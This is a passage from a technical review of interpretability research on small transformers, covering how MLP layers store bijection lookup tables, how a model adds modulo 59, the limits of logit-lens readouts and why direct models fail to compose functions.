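Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that sharing has a limit, because computing $m'$ features requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ hidden units and $m' \log m'$ parameters for a broad class of problems. They also give a scheme for pairwise ANDs that nearly reaches these bounds. The formulas omit constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate the smallest MLP for 210 entries, but they do show that the number of units can grow much more slowly than the number of entries. Similarly, Garcia and colleagues give a construction for facts in general that stores $F$ facts with roughly $F \log F$ parameters, which is the best possible rate. They point out that storing each fact in its own unit doesn't achieve this rate.

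A trained MLP with 500 hidden units could therefore store each of the 210 entries in a single unit, in a pair of units, or across all the units. The size experiment would give much the same result in each case. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording every hidden unit on all 210 pairs, or by switching off one unit at a time and checking whether exactly one entry goes wrong. Ramesh and colleagues studied trained MLPs only through the size experiment and by decoding the residual stream before and after each layer, and neither method examines single units. Their results support the claim that the MLP contains the table, but provide little information about how the table is laid out.

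Whatever the layout, an MLP can work as a replaceable part. Cabannes and colleagues showed this by retraining only the last MLP of a copying model on parity. Garcia and colleagues replaced a transformer's MLP with one that stored different versions of some facts. The model got the altered facts right almost every time and kept the others intact, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they changed a tenth of the facts.

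### Addition modulo 59

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) examined the inputs and outputs of a trained MLP more closely in a related task. In *Assign and Add*, they trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 59, which means adding them and subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more. Adding a fixed number such as 19 is a bijection on the numbers from 0 to 58, because subtracting 19 modulo 59 undoes it. One number can therefore be treated as the operator and the other as the data symbol, which gives 59 bijections on 59 symbols.

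Variables can also stand in for the numbers. In the prompt f 17 a 42 + f 19 =, the first four tokens assign 17 to f and 42 to a, and the model should answer 36, the sum of 17 and 19. The plus sign comes before the operands so that the model can use it when processing them, since each position in this kind of transformer has no access to later tokens. There are twelve possible variables, and padding tokens in random places stop the model from relying on fixed positions for the assignments. An addition can contain zero, one or two variables.

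The model has two layers with one attention head each, and its vectors have 128 entries. Only the second layer has an MLP, with 512 hidden units. Exoo and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP because the model didn't need it, and they left out biases and normalisation to make the analysis easier.

They also removed about 30% of the $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible pairs of numbers from the training data, in every form. For example, if 1 + 3 was removed, the model never trained on 1 + 3, on c + 3 where c stood for 1, or on 1 + c where c stood for 3. Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign during training. The trained model got 99.4% of the removed number pairs right, and 99.6% of the cases with variables on an unfamiliar side. In further training runs, the model needed about a quarter of all number pairs to generalise to the rest.

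#### What the MLP receives

The two attention layers find the operands. In each assignment, the first layer copies the variable's name from the preceding token to the number. It also copies the two operands to the equals sign. The second layer matches the variable names at the equals sign to those at the numbers, and copies the matching numbers to the equals sign. If an operand is already a number, the head copies it directly.

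Exoo and colleagues then tested whether attention merely adds the vectors for the two operands. Let $\mathrm{OV}_2(n)$ be the vector that the second attention layer writes when it copies the number $n$. If attention only adds these vectors, the residual stream before the MLP should point in the same direction as $\mathrm{OV}_2(n) + \mathrm{OV}_2(m)$ for operands $n$ and $m$. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was very close to 1, and it was much lower when the researchers shuffled the operands. The residual stream before the MLP was also nearly the same for 3 + 4 as for the same addition with a variable standing for 3, but it differed between prompts with different additions. Whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables therefore makes hardly any difference to the MLP's input.

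Probes, linear classifiers trained separately on the model's activations, failed to predict the model's answer from the residual stream before the MLP but succeeded after it. Both operands could still be fully present before the MLP. Adding 3 and adding 4 are different bijections, so no linear readout of a plain sum of operand vectors can get all the answers right. The probe results thus confirm that attention delivers something like a plain sum. The MLP is the only nonlinear part of the model after that point, so it must compute the answer from that sum.

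The most direct evidence comes from running part of the network by itself. Exoo and colleagues fed the MLP the predicted sum, with no prompt and no attention weights, and passed the result to the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(\mathrm{OV}_2(n) + \mathrm{OV}_2(m)\big).$$

Over all 3,481 pairs this was right 99.94% of the time, with about two wrong answers. These parts are therefore enough to do the addition, even for pairs that never occurred in training. They include part of the attention layer, because the matrices behind $\mathrm{OV}_2$ transform each number as the head copies it. This linear map acts on each operand separately, so it can't add them modulo 59, but it can put them into a form that suits the MLP. In that sense attention and the MLP share the computation, a possibility Cabannes and colleagues also acknowledged for their own models.

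#### Which part the model learns first

The isolated addition circuit became accurate within the first 5,000 training steps, while the model still handled variables badly. Around step 5,300, attention rather suddenly began to fetch the numbers behind the variables, and accuracy rose on additions that contained them. The model learned to handle variables on an unfamiliar side of the plus sign last, after about step 14,500, when attention to one neglected variable improved. Huang and colleagues had to impose this order in the simpler case of their proof by training the MLP before the attention layer. Here the order arose on its own, presumably because the training data included plain additions, in which the numbers are easy to find.

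Exoo and colleagues also prove a limited version of this for a simplified model in which the first attention layer and the addition MLP already work. If there are many more numbers and positions than variables, a single training step on one-variable additions gives the second attention layer most of what it needs to match variable names. The attention layer's gradient passes through the MLP, so when the MLP can already add, training shifts attention toward the right number.

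The detailed analysis covers one training run. A second run had similar jumps in accuracy at different times. The researchers expect the same mechanism in other runs, but they didn't repeat the whole analysis.

### Stored tables and computed rules

This MLP is not the kind of table used in the construction, which would need one hidden unit per pair, or 3,481 units. The MLP has 512. A plain table also couldn't contain the removed pairs, because the model was never trained on their answers. The MLP must have learned something about addition that applies to pairs outside its training data.

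Earlier research on modular addition suggests what this is. Networks often represent each number as a position on a circle, using waves of various frequencies, known as Fourier features. Exoo and colleagues predicted that the input to a hidden unit with frequency $k$ would be

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha\right) + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants of that unit. They show a nearly perfect match for one hidden unit, with a frequency of 11. A single unit can't establish that the whole layer works in this way, but the result agrees with what others have found in similar networks. Such a unit is very different from one that stores a table entry. It responds in varying degrees to most of the 3,481 pairs instead of to just one.

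An idealised MLP from the theoretical part of the same paper shows how waves can add. Write $\omega = e^{2\pi i/59}$, a complex number whose powers go once around the circle in 59 steps. The MLP has 59 hidden units, one for each $j$ from 1 to 59. Unit $j$ receives $\omega^{jn} + \omega^{jm}$, a sum of one term per operand, and squares it:

$$\left(\omega^{jn} + \omega^{jm}\right)^2 = \omega^{2jn} + 2\,\omega^{j(n+m)} + \omega^{2jm}.$$

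The square has the same role as the ReLU in the lookup table. Squaring produces a term that depends on $n + m$ because multiplying powers adds their exponents. To score a possible answer $s$, the second matrix multiplies the output of unit $j$ by $\omega^{-js}$ and averages over all the units. The waves cancel unless the exponents match, so $n + m$ gets a score of 2, $2n$ and $2m$ each get 1, and everything else gets 0. For 1 + 3, the correct answer, 4, gets the highest score, 2, while 2 and 6 each get 1. The same 59 units handle every pair, whether or not it occurred in training.

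The random bijections of Ramesh and colleagues have no such shortcut, so the MLP essentially has to store their entries in some form. The model can still generalise to new chains, because training shows it the functions' individual entries and leaves out only combinations of them. The smallest case is an exception because swapping two symbols is the same as adding 1 modulo 2, which makes XOR both a four-entry table and a rule.

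Even when a rule exists, an MLP may instead memorise individual answers, as in a lookup table. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer MLPs on 80% of all pairs in a modular addition task, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. What the networks learned depended on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. Without it, the networks learned every training answer, including the random ones, but got none of the unseen pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they reproduced nearly all the answers, including the random ones and those for unseen pairs, so they must have combined the rule with a list of exceptions. At 0.0005 they learned the rule but not the exceptions, and at 0.001 training failed altogether. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) had found the same general effect in one-layer transformers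 and three-layer MLPs, with more weight decay favouring the rule over memorised answers.

Wang and colleagues also tracked individual hidden units and found that weight decay shrank most of them to almost nothing. The few that grew mostly settled on one dominant frequency, and almost all of their growth came from the correct answers rather than the random ones.

Accuracy on the training pairs doesn't distinguish a stored table from a computed rule. In modular addition, testing the model on unseen pairs can distinguish them. This test doesn't work for a random bijection, because a model can't infer an entry it has never seen unless it is the only one missing. For example, a model that has learned nine of ten outputs could infer the tenth, because only one symbol is left.

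## Where the answer becomes readable, layer by layer

If attention only fetches the operator and the MLP looks up the result, the answer should appear in the residual stream only after the MLP. Ramesh and colleagues looked for this pattern by decoding the residual stream at every layer. The resulting curves are their main evidence about how the deeper models work.

### Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

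A transformer normally uses its unembedding matrix only once, after the last block. But the residual stream has the same number of entries at every depth, so one can apply the matrix anywhere. The measurement has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream at the current position after every attention layer and every MLP layer. In the earlier notation these vectors are $h'_\ell$ and $h_\ell$, and a twelve-layer model gives 24 of them.
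2. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Take the token with the highest score as the prediction at that point.
4. Check whether this is the correct next symbol $y$, and average over many prompts.

The two accuracies for layer $\ell$ are therefore

$$A^{\mathrm{attn}}_\ell = \Pr\!\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h'_\ell)\big)_v = y\Big], \qquad A^{\mathrm{MLP}}_\ell = \Pr\!\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)_v = y\Big],$$

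where norm is the model's final normalisation. Ramesh and colleagues averaged over 1,000 data strings and 200 chains. They mention the unembedding matrix and a softmax but not the normalisation, which can affect the ranking because it gives each entry its own learned weight.

Most researchers call this readout the logit lens. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* describes it as showing which token the model would produce if all later blocks added nothing.

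The hand-built transformer shows what the readout should look like if the hypothesis is right. After attention, the residual stream contains b + F. If the embedding table also serves as the unembedding matrix, b and F each score 1, and the correct answer, a, scores 0 unless the function leaves b unchanged. A random bijection leaves one symbol unchanged on average, so with ten symbols, accuracy after attention should be no more than about 10%. After the MLP, only a is left, so accuracy should be 100%.

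Ramesh and colleagues call their method a linear probe, with its parameters fixed to those of the unembedding layer. The term more often refers to a trained probe, which has its own weights for each layer:

$$\hat{p}_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Researchers fit $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to labelled examples. For ten symbols and vectors of 120 entries, these contain 1,210 numbers per layer. A trained probe can find information in whatever direction the model stores it, while the unembedding readout finds only information already in the output format. A trained probe can also look for things that have no token. For example, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the unembedding readout to measure the right answer's lead over its best competitor at each layer, and a trained probe to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

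### The curves for one to sixty layers

The main curve comes from the twelve-layer model that Ramesh and colleagues trained on 100 random chains in the step-by-step format. Readout accuracy rises only in the last few layers. It jumps sharply right after MLP layers and rarely rises after attention layers.

Ramesh and colleagues repeated the measurement on models of fifteen different depths, from one layer to sixty. In most models, accuracy rose in the second half of the network, with sharp increases after the MLPs in the last few layers. The rise was more gradual in the deeper models. The deepest models may also have learned the task less well, because in a separate experiment with 50 training chains, accuracy fell when the number of layers became very large. Ramesh and colleagues attribute that fall to difficulties with optimisation.

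In the one-layer model, accuracy did not rise after attention but rose sharply after the MLP. Because the MLP is the only layer left after attention, reading the stream at that point gives exactly the output the model would produce with its MLP switched off, provided the readout includes the final normalisation. The one-layer model therefore needs its MLP to get the answer. The same reasoning applies to the last MLP in a model of any depth, but not to earlier ones. Reading the stream after layer 6 of a twelve-layer model amounts to switching off the six remaining layers together, which reveals little about any one of them.

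The one-layer model's curve and attention map together make a good case that its MLP does the lookup. Ramesh and colleagues conclude from the curve that the function is "entirely computed in the MLP layers". The curve alone doesn't establish this, because attention could have computed the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read, leaving the MLP only to convert it. But the model's fixed attention map suggests that attention delivers only a plain sum of operator and symbol, which doesn't yet contain the answer in any linearly readable form.

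The case is weaker for the twelve-layer model, which has many attention layers and MLPs before the first jump. One layer is enough for the task, so the late jumps don't mean that the task requires that much depth. The training loss depends only on the last layer's output, so making the answer readable earlier doesn't lower it. The model could compute the answer in layer 3 and carry it in another form until layer 10.

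### Are the functions spread over several MLPs?

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that deeper models spread the functions over several MLP layers, which could also explain the shape of the curves, because accuracy would then rise in steps. Suppose that four MLPs each store a quarter of the functions, that the chains use all functions equally often, and that the readout is at chance (10%) until the right MLP has acted. After the first MLP, a quarter of the answers are readable and the rest are still at chance, so the average accuracy is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%. It rises to 55%, 77.5% and 100% after the second, third and fourth. With more MLPs, the steps would be smaller and the rise more gradual, as in the deeper models.

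But the same average curve would appear if every MLP made all the functions a little more readable. Plotting a separate curve for each function would distinguish the two cases. If different MLPs store different functions, each curve should have one large jump, at a layer that varies by function. Switching off one MLP should then disable the functions stored in it and leave the others mostly intact. Ramesh and colleagues report neither test, so their suggestion remains a conjecture.

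### One set of curves, two conclusions

In the paper's first version, *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?* (November 2023), Ramesh, Khona and colleagues drew a different conclusion from these curves. They wrote in the abstract that the attention layers in the second half of the model "are critical to compositionality". In the workshop version's abstract, they wrote slightly more cautiously that these layers "seem critical".

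Ramesh and colleagues had already noticed that accuracy jumped after MLP layers. They attributed the jumps to attention selecting the right inputs for those MLPs, and also cited the failure of the LSTMs, which have no attention. In the February 2024 version, their conclusion became that attention layers select the function and feed-forward layers (another name for MLPs) execute it. In the anonymous manuscript they submitted to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they wrote that attention layers "seem to select" the function, but the published ICML version omits "seem to".

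The two conclusions are compatible, since an MLP can't look up the right entry unless attention has fetched the operator. The later conclusion is more specific because it also gives the MLP a role. But both versions describe the layer-by-layer measurement the same way, with the same model, 1,000 data strings and 200 chains. The later version relies more on the one-layer attention map and on the agreement with the hand-built transformer. In the November version, the researchers still "speculate" that the two tokens receiving attention are the operator and the intermediate output, while in the later version they state it as fact.

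The caption under the plots for the fifteen depths didn't change with the text. In the November, February and published ICML versions, it states that accuracy rises sharply "after an attention layer across all architectures". This contradicts the main text of the ICML paper, which cites the same plots as evidence that the sharp increases come after MLP layers and that accuracy rarely rises after attention. The appendix text next to the plots and the caption of the twelve-layer curve also place the jumps after the MLPs, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake.

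### What the readout misses

A jump in accuracy after an MLP shows that the answer became readable there, but the preceding attention layer may still have done something important. The readout is especially likely to miss attention's contribution in these models, because the unembedding matrix is also the embedding table, in which nearly all operator vectors are orthogonal to the data vectors. The score of each data symbol is the dot product of the stream with that symbol's vector. If attention copies F to the current position in its original form, adding F changes none of these scores, apart from the effect of normalisation, so the accuracy curve stays flat even though the model now has the one piece of information it lacked.

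Attention may also write the operator or the data symbol in some other direction. The vocabulary has about 36 tokens: ten data symbols, twenty bijections, five identity tokens and a start marker. Their vectors span at most 36 of the residual stream's 120 dimensions. The readout doesn't detect anything in the other 84 or more, again apart from its effect on the normalisation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, likewise warns that language models in general may later rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

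The unembedding matrix could still show some of what the accuracy curve misses, because the operators are tokens too. One could record how often the current operator scores highest among all operators after each attention layer. If attention copies operators in their original form, as in the hand-built transformer, this frequency should rise before the answer becomes readable. If it stayed flat, attention might still have delivered the operator in another form that only a trained probe could find.

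### What a trained probe or an ablation would add

In the twelve-layer model, a probe trained to find the current operator would show at which layer the operator reaches the current position. A second probe, trained to find the answer, would show whether the MLPs look up the answer at the jumps or only translate it into the output format. If this probe found the answer several layers before the unembedding readout did, the late MLPs would be translating an existing answer. If it found the answer only at the jumps, the lookup would probably happen there. Exoo and colleagues got this second result for the MLP in their addition model.

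A successful probe still doesn't prove that the model uses the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probes with activation patching in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches containing the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A trained probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, so it couldn't show which layer mattered, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

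An ablation, which removes a layer's output, tests whether the model needs that layer. Patching is more informative for the bijection task because we can predict how the answer should change. In the running example, F sends b to a, while G sends b to c. Suppose we run the model on a prompt that starts with F, but replace one attention layer's output with its output on a prompt that starts with G. If that layer delivers the operator, the final answer should change from a to c. The readout right after the layer should be wrong both with and without the replacement, since the MLP has not yet acted. Together, these results would be strong evidence that attention selects the function without executing it.

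In a deep model, several attention layers may deliver the same operator. Replacing one layer's output might then do little, and a test would have to patch several layers at once. Zhang and colleagues found such redundancy among attention heads in their group multiplication task. Ramesh and colleagues report no ablation or patching experiments.

### How reliable the readout is in other models

Barez and colleagues point out that the unembedding readout assumes a middle layer already uses the format the output layer expects. This assumption often fails early in a network, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the readout's failure there as well established. In those layers, the readout's top predictions were mostly outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably just because most of the vocabulary is. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings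 that the readout favours certain tokens and fails completely on some language models, including BLOOM and OPT. Some researchers therefore limit where they use it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, applies it only to the last ten layers and doesn't treat the result as direct causal evidence.

A model's general bias toward certain words can also distort the readout. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests whether the readout distinguishes image patches of dogs from patches of cats. In one large model, the results were weak and unstable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 "dog" scored higher than "cat" even on cat patches.

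Fitted readouts try to correct for the change of format by transforming the residual stream before they apply the unembedding matrix:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(T_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The ordinary readout leaves the stream unchanged, so $T_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains $T_\ell$ and a constant vector to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens estimates $T_\ell$ from how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer.

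The choice of readout can greatly change where an answer seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes a phrase that pairs "best of times" with "worst". With the ordinary readout, the relevant computation was visible only in layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers looked like noise. The tuned lens made it visible six layers earlier. The late rise in the twelve-layer bijection model could be misleading in the same way.

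Fitted readouts are not always better, however. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the ordinary readout with a tuned lens in a small exploratory check, and the results hardly changed. In *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the ordinary readout at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so when a model computes in several steps, the lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the intermediate ones.

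A trained probe does not always find more than a fixed readout. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 cases in which the language model Minerva-7B gave a wrong answer, and tested whether the right answer was present in the model's middle layers. The Jacobian lens found it in 25 cases, the ordinary readout in 21 and a trained linear probe in 14. The difference between the Jacobian lens and the ordinary readout could easily be due to chance, but the probe did clearly worse than the Jacobian lens.

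Some of these problems are smaller in the bijection models. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes that a word such as "bug" has only one row in the unembedding matrix for all its senses, so its score can't distinguish the insect from the software fault. Each symbol in the bijection task has only one meaning. The symbols are also equally frequent in the random input strings, so the model is less likely to favor some of them regardless of input. The jumps in accuracy occur in the last few layers, where the format should be closest to the output format. A gradual change of format across the network wouldn't explain why accuracy jumps after an MLP but not after the attention layer just before it.

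A fitted readout might help explain the late rise, but it probably wouldn't reveal the operator's contribution. It is still linear apart from the final rescaling, so it has the same limit as any linear readout of a plain sum of operator and symbol.

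## Composing several bijections in one forward pass

The attention maps and layer-by-layer curves of Ramesh and colleagues come from step-by-step models. In the direct format, a model given the prompt F G b d c has to write d right after reading c, because F sends b to a and G sends a to d. The intermediate output a never appears in the text, so the model can hold it only in the residual stream and must apply F at one depth and G at a greater depth.

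### One block for each function

Ramesh and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist (Theorem C.2 in their paper). As in their one-layer construction, the prompt has three operator tokens and one data token, but the model now has three blocks. Each position vector consists of three parts, and block $k$ compares only the $k$-th parts. In part 1, the data token's position matches that of the first operator, in part 2 that of the second, and in part 3 that of the third. Block $k$ therefore fetches operator $k$, and its MLP looks up the result. With the prompt F G F b, all the work happens at position 4:

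| Block | Residual stream after attention | Residual stream after the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b + F | a |
| 2 | a + G | d |
| 3 | d + F | b |

Each MLP also erases the old symbol and operator. In the one-layer model, this only kept them from competing with the answer. Here the next lookup depends on it, because if b were still present in block 2, the stream would contain a + b + G, and the table would return G's outputs for both a and b. Each operator position also reads from itself, which doubles its operator vector in block 1 and brings it to three times its original size by the end of block 2. To compensate, block 2 copies only half of what it reads, and block 3 only a third.

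The three MLPs have identical weights, so the model stores the whole lookup table three times. Composing five functions would take five blocks. With 21 functions and ten symbols, each table would need 21 × 10 = 210 hidden units, and five copies would need 1,050. The twelve-layer model has room for this, with 480 hidden units in every block.

Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the chain's length, unless the model is extremely wide. One very wide layer could store every chain as a separate function, but there are more than four million chains.

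A related task needs far fewer layers. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study chains that alternate between $k$ bijections given in the prompt and $k$ fixed ones that the model must learn. They construct a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers that solves this task exactly. The first layer joins each learned bijection to the given one that follows it. Every later layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the chain into one twice as long, so four layers can apply sixteen bijections, eight of each kind.

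This works because the prompt lists each given bijection entry by entry. Each entry has its own position, so the model can work out in parallel what a stretch of the chain does to every possible symbol. The model also has no causal mask, so earlier positions can read later ones. Neither condition holds in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, where prompts name each function with a single token. The result shows that a chain of $L$ functions does not always require $L$ layers, but it doesn't refute their conjecture.

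### Why the tables need copies at several depths

Suppose only layer 3 stores F and only layer 7 stores G. The model can then apply F followed by G, which turns c into d and then into b. In the other order, G should turn c into a, and F should turn a back into c. But the model computes a only at layer 7, and no later layer can apply F. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that a direct model may have to learn copies of F and G at several layers. A step-by-step model avoids this problem because it outputs a and then starts a new pass from the first layer.

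A second copy of F above layer 7 would be enough for this pair. Longer chains can require more copies, such as F F F F F, which needs F at five depths. The construction in Theorem C.2 can handle any chain of three operators because every block has the complete table.

If a model has to learn each copy separately, it also needs more varied training data. Ramesh and colleagues estimate how much more with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect all of $n$ different coupons. The expected number is

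$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

or about 77 for 21 functions. They assume that a step-by-step model learns a function wherever it appears. Each chain contains five functions, so about 77 / 5 ≈ 15 random chains should be enough. They assume that a direct model learns only the copy for the step at which the function appears. It then has to complete a separate collection for each of the five steps, which takes at least 77 chains. In general, $n$ functions in chains of length $L$ require on the order of $n \log n$ chains in the direct format and $(n \log n)/L$ in the step-by-step format, a difference of order $L$. The estimate also assumes that attention always selects the right functions and that one appearance is enough to learn a function, so it is only a rough guide.

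Both arguments apply to chains in which any function can appear at any position. But Ramesh and colleagues trained and tested their direct models on in-order chains, where each function can appear at only one step. A model for these chains needs each function at only one depth, so the arguments no longer predict a difference between the direct and step-by-step formats. A hundred random in-order chains almost certainly include every function in its proper position. If copying and coverage were the only obstacles, direct models should need about as many in-order chains as step-by-step models do.

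### Accuracy in the direct format

Direct models did much worse. Ramesh and colleagues trained them on up to 2,000 of the 3,125 in-order chains of five bijections and measured accuracy on all 3,125, including the training chains. The last column below gives the accuracy a model would get if it memorised its training chains and guessed on the rest, getting one symbol in ten right by chance.

| Training chains | Share of all chains | Measured accuracy | Memory and guessing |
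|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 66% | 68% |

These models' accuracy never exceeds what memorisation and guessing would give, so they show no sign of generalising. In the step-by-step format, 100 training chains were enough for 100% accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried chains of only two functions, with 25 choices for each, or 625 pairs. In one experiment, both functions were bijections. The other experiment paired a bijection with a permutation, which rearranges the six positions without changing the symbols.

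| Functions | Training pairs | Measured accuracy | Memory and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bijections | 100 | 21% | 24% |
| Two bijections | 250 | 44% | 46% |
| Two bijections | 500 | 88% | 82% |
| Bijection and permutation | 50 | 41% | 17% |
| Bijection and permutation | 100 | 87% | 24% |
| Bijection and permutation | 250 | 99% | 46% |

With two bijections, if the model got all 500 training pairs right, its average accuracy of 88% implies that it also got about 40% of the symbols right on the 125 unseen pairs. This is well above chance, so Ramesh and colleagues' conclusion that the model fails on those pairs is a little too strong. It is still far from reliable composition. If errors on the six symbols were independent, the model would get a complete output string right only about 0.4% of the time.

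Combining a bijection with a permutation clearly works. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is because the two functions act on "orthogonal features" of the input, since the bijection changes the symbol and the permutation changes its position. It may matter more that the two functions can be applied in either order. Reversing b d c gives c d b, which F turns into d b a; applying F first gives a b d, which also reverses to d b a. Since attention can carry out the permutation by choosing which symbol to fetch, each output symbol requires only one table lookup. Two bijections require two lookups, and the second can't start until the first has finished.

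The successful models needed at least two or three layers, possibly because a model has to read the permutation's operator token before it can fetch the right symbol. LSTMs trained on 250 pairs did worse on the same task, reaching at most 69% accuracy. If this figure is also an average over all 625 pairs, it is higher than memory and guessing would give, so the best LSTM generalised to some extent, although Ramesh and colleagues report that none did.

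### A solution exists, but training doesn't find it

Theorem C.2 shows that a direct model can compose bijections. The training data also contain enough information to do so. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two functions for the first position, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ two for the second. If the training set contains three of the four possible pairs, they determine the fourth:

$$G_2 \circ F_2 = (G_2 \circ F_1) \circ (G_1 \circ F_1)^{-1} \circ (G_1 \circ F_2).$$

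With 500 of the 625 pairs in the training set, nearly every missing pair can be worked out this way, usually by many routes.

But gradient descent can also reduce the training loss by memorising each chain as a single table, without finding the component functions. The MLPs of the twelve-layer model have about 1.4 million weights, which is more than enough to store 2,000 bijections on ten symbols, since these take only about 44,000 bits. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours such solutions. They add that recovering the separate functions from their compositions is computationally hard, and compare it to finding the smallest set of elements that generates a group. That comparison may exaggerate the difficulty for pairs, because the formula above is so simple, but nothing in gradient descent makes a network use the formula.

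Wang and colleagues study their own task with learners that see only averages over the training distribution, with some error, which is a common approximation of gradient descent. They prove that if all training examples are full-length chains, such a learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with $k$. If the data also contain chains of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent on their transformer learns the task with a number of examples that grows only polynomially. The result is essentially the same whether the model gets the short chains first or all lengths at once. The early layers can learn from short chains before the later layers work.

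This may be relevant to the failures on bijections, because the in-order training sets contain few short chains. Of the 3,125 chains, only 20 have one real function and 160 have two, while 94% have three or more. A random set of 2,000 would include about 13 chains with one real function. Ramesh and colleagues don't report direct models trained on both the base set and longer chains, so it is unclear whether more short chains would help. The exponential lower bound doesn't necessarily apply here, because Wang and colleagues place freshly drawn bijections between the learned ones, which scrambles every intermediate output.

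### When a new chain is not a new function

A direct model can also do well on unseen chains without composing the functions. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains equivalent if they give the same outputs. For example, if I is the identity, the prompts F I G and I F G differ, but both apply F and then G. A model that has memorised the result for one can get the other right by ignoring the identity.

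The researchers tested direct models on chains of two to six random bijections, with 80% of the chains in the training set. Without identity functions in the chains, the models scored exactly 0% on unseen chains. Padding the chains to length seven with identities made accuracy on unseen chains nearly perfect. Padding makes each task longer, but it also gives two real functions 21 possible placements among the seven positions, and a random split puts some of these placements in the training set and others in the test set.

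Pruthi and colleagues isolated this effect in a controlled experiment. They used all 5,040 orderings of six bijections and one identity, which form 720 groups of seven equivalent chains, and varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in the training set. Accuracy depended strongly on this share, though models usually needed to see four or five members of a group before they got the others right. Models with absolute position vectors stopped improving when about half of the groups were shared between the training and test sets. Most of their failures were on chains that began with the identity.

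The same pattern appeared with text functions such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels. On chains of six, accuracy rose from under 1% with no shared equivalences to about 78% when all were shared. Here Pruthi and colleagues counted chains as equivalent if their outputs agreed on at least 1% of test strings. When they required 95% agreement, models scored 84% even when no equivalences counted as shared, so partial overlaps between chains must be enough to raise accuracy greatly.

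Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the direct models of Ramesh and colleagues scored above zero because the averages included training chains and because identity padding created equivalent chains. The averaging alone is enough to explain the results for five bijections. The padding explanation doesn't apply to those results, because each function in an in-order chain is tied to its position. Moving an identity would push another function out of place, so no two in-order chains are equivalent, apart from coincidences. Equivalent chains do occur when the same functions are available at every position, and then only 1,365 of the 3,125 chains are distinct.

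The zeros are strong evidence that direct training on bijections often produces no composition at all, but the conditions were demanding. There were only about thirty possible pairs of two bijections, compared with 625 in the experiment of Ramesh and colleagues. A single wrong symbol also made an answer wrong, so a model that got 40% of symbols right on unseen pairs would still score close to zero. Too little depth is probably not the cause, because most of the models had three layers, which should be enough for two functions, and twelve-layer models gave similar results.

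Pruthi and colleagues also measure what they call module coverage, meaning how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. For positions, the measure is

$$D_{\mathrm{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the function at position $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if every function is equally common at each position in training and in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as it increased. For direct models this is what the copying argument predicts, since a function that rarely comes fourth gives the model little practice at applying it in the fourth step. But step-by-step models, which need only one copy, also got worse, so missing copies can't be the whole explanation.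 The study measures only accuracy and does not examine where the models store anything.

### Facts that the model can use only in the first step

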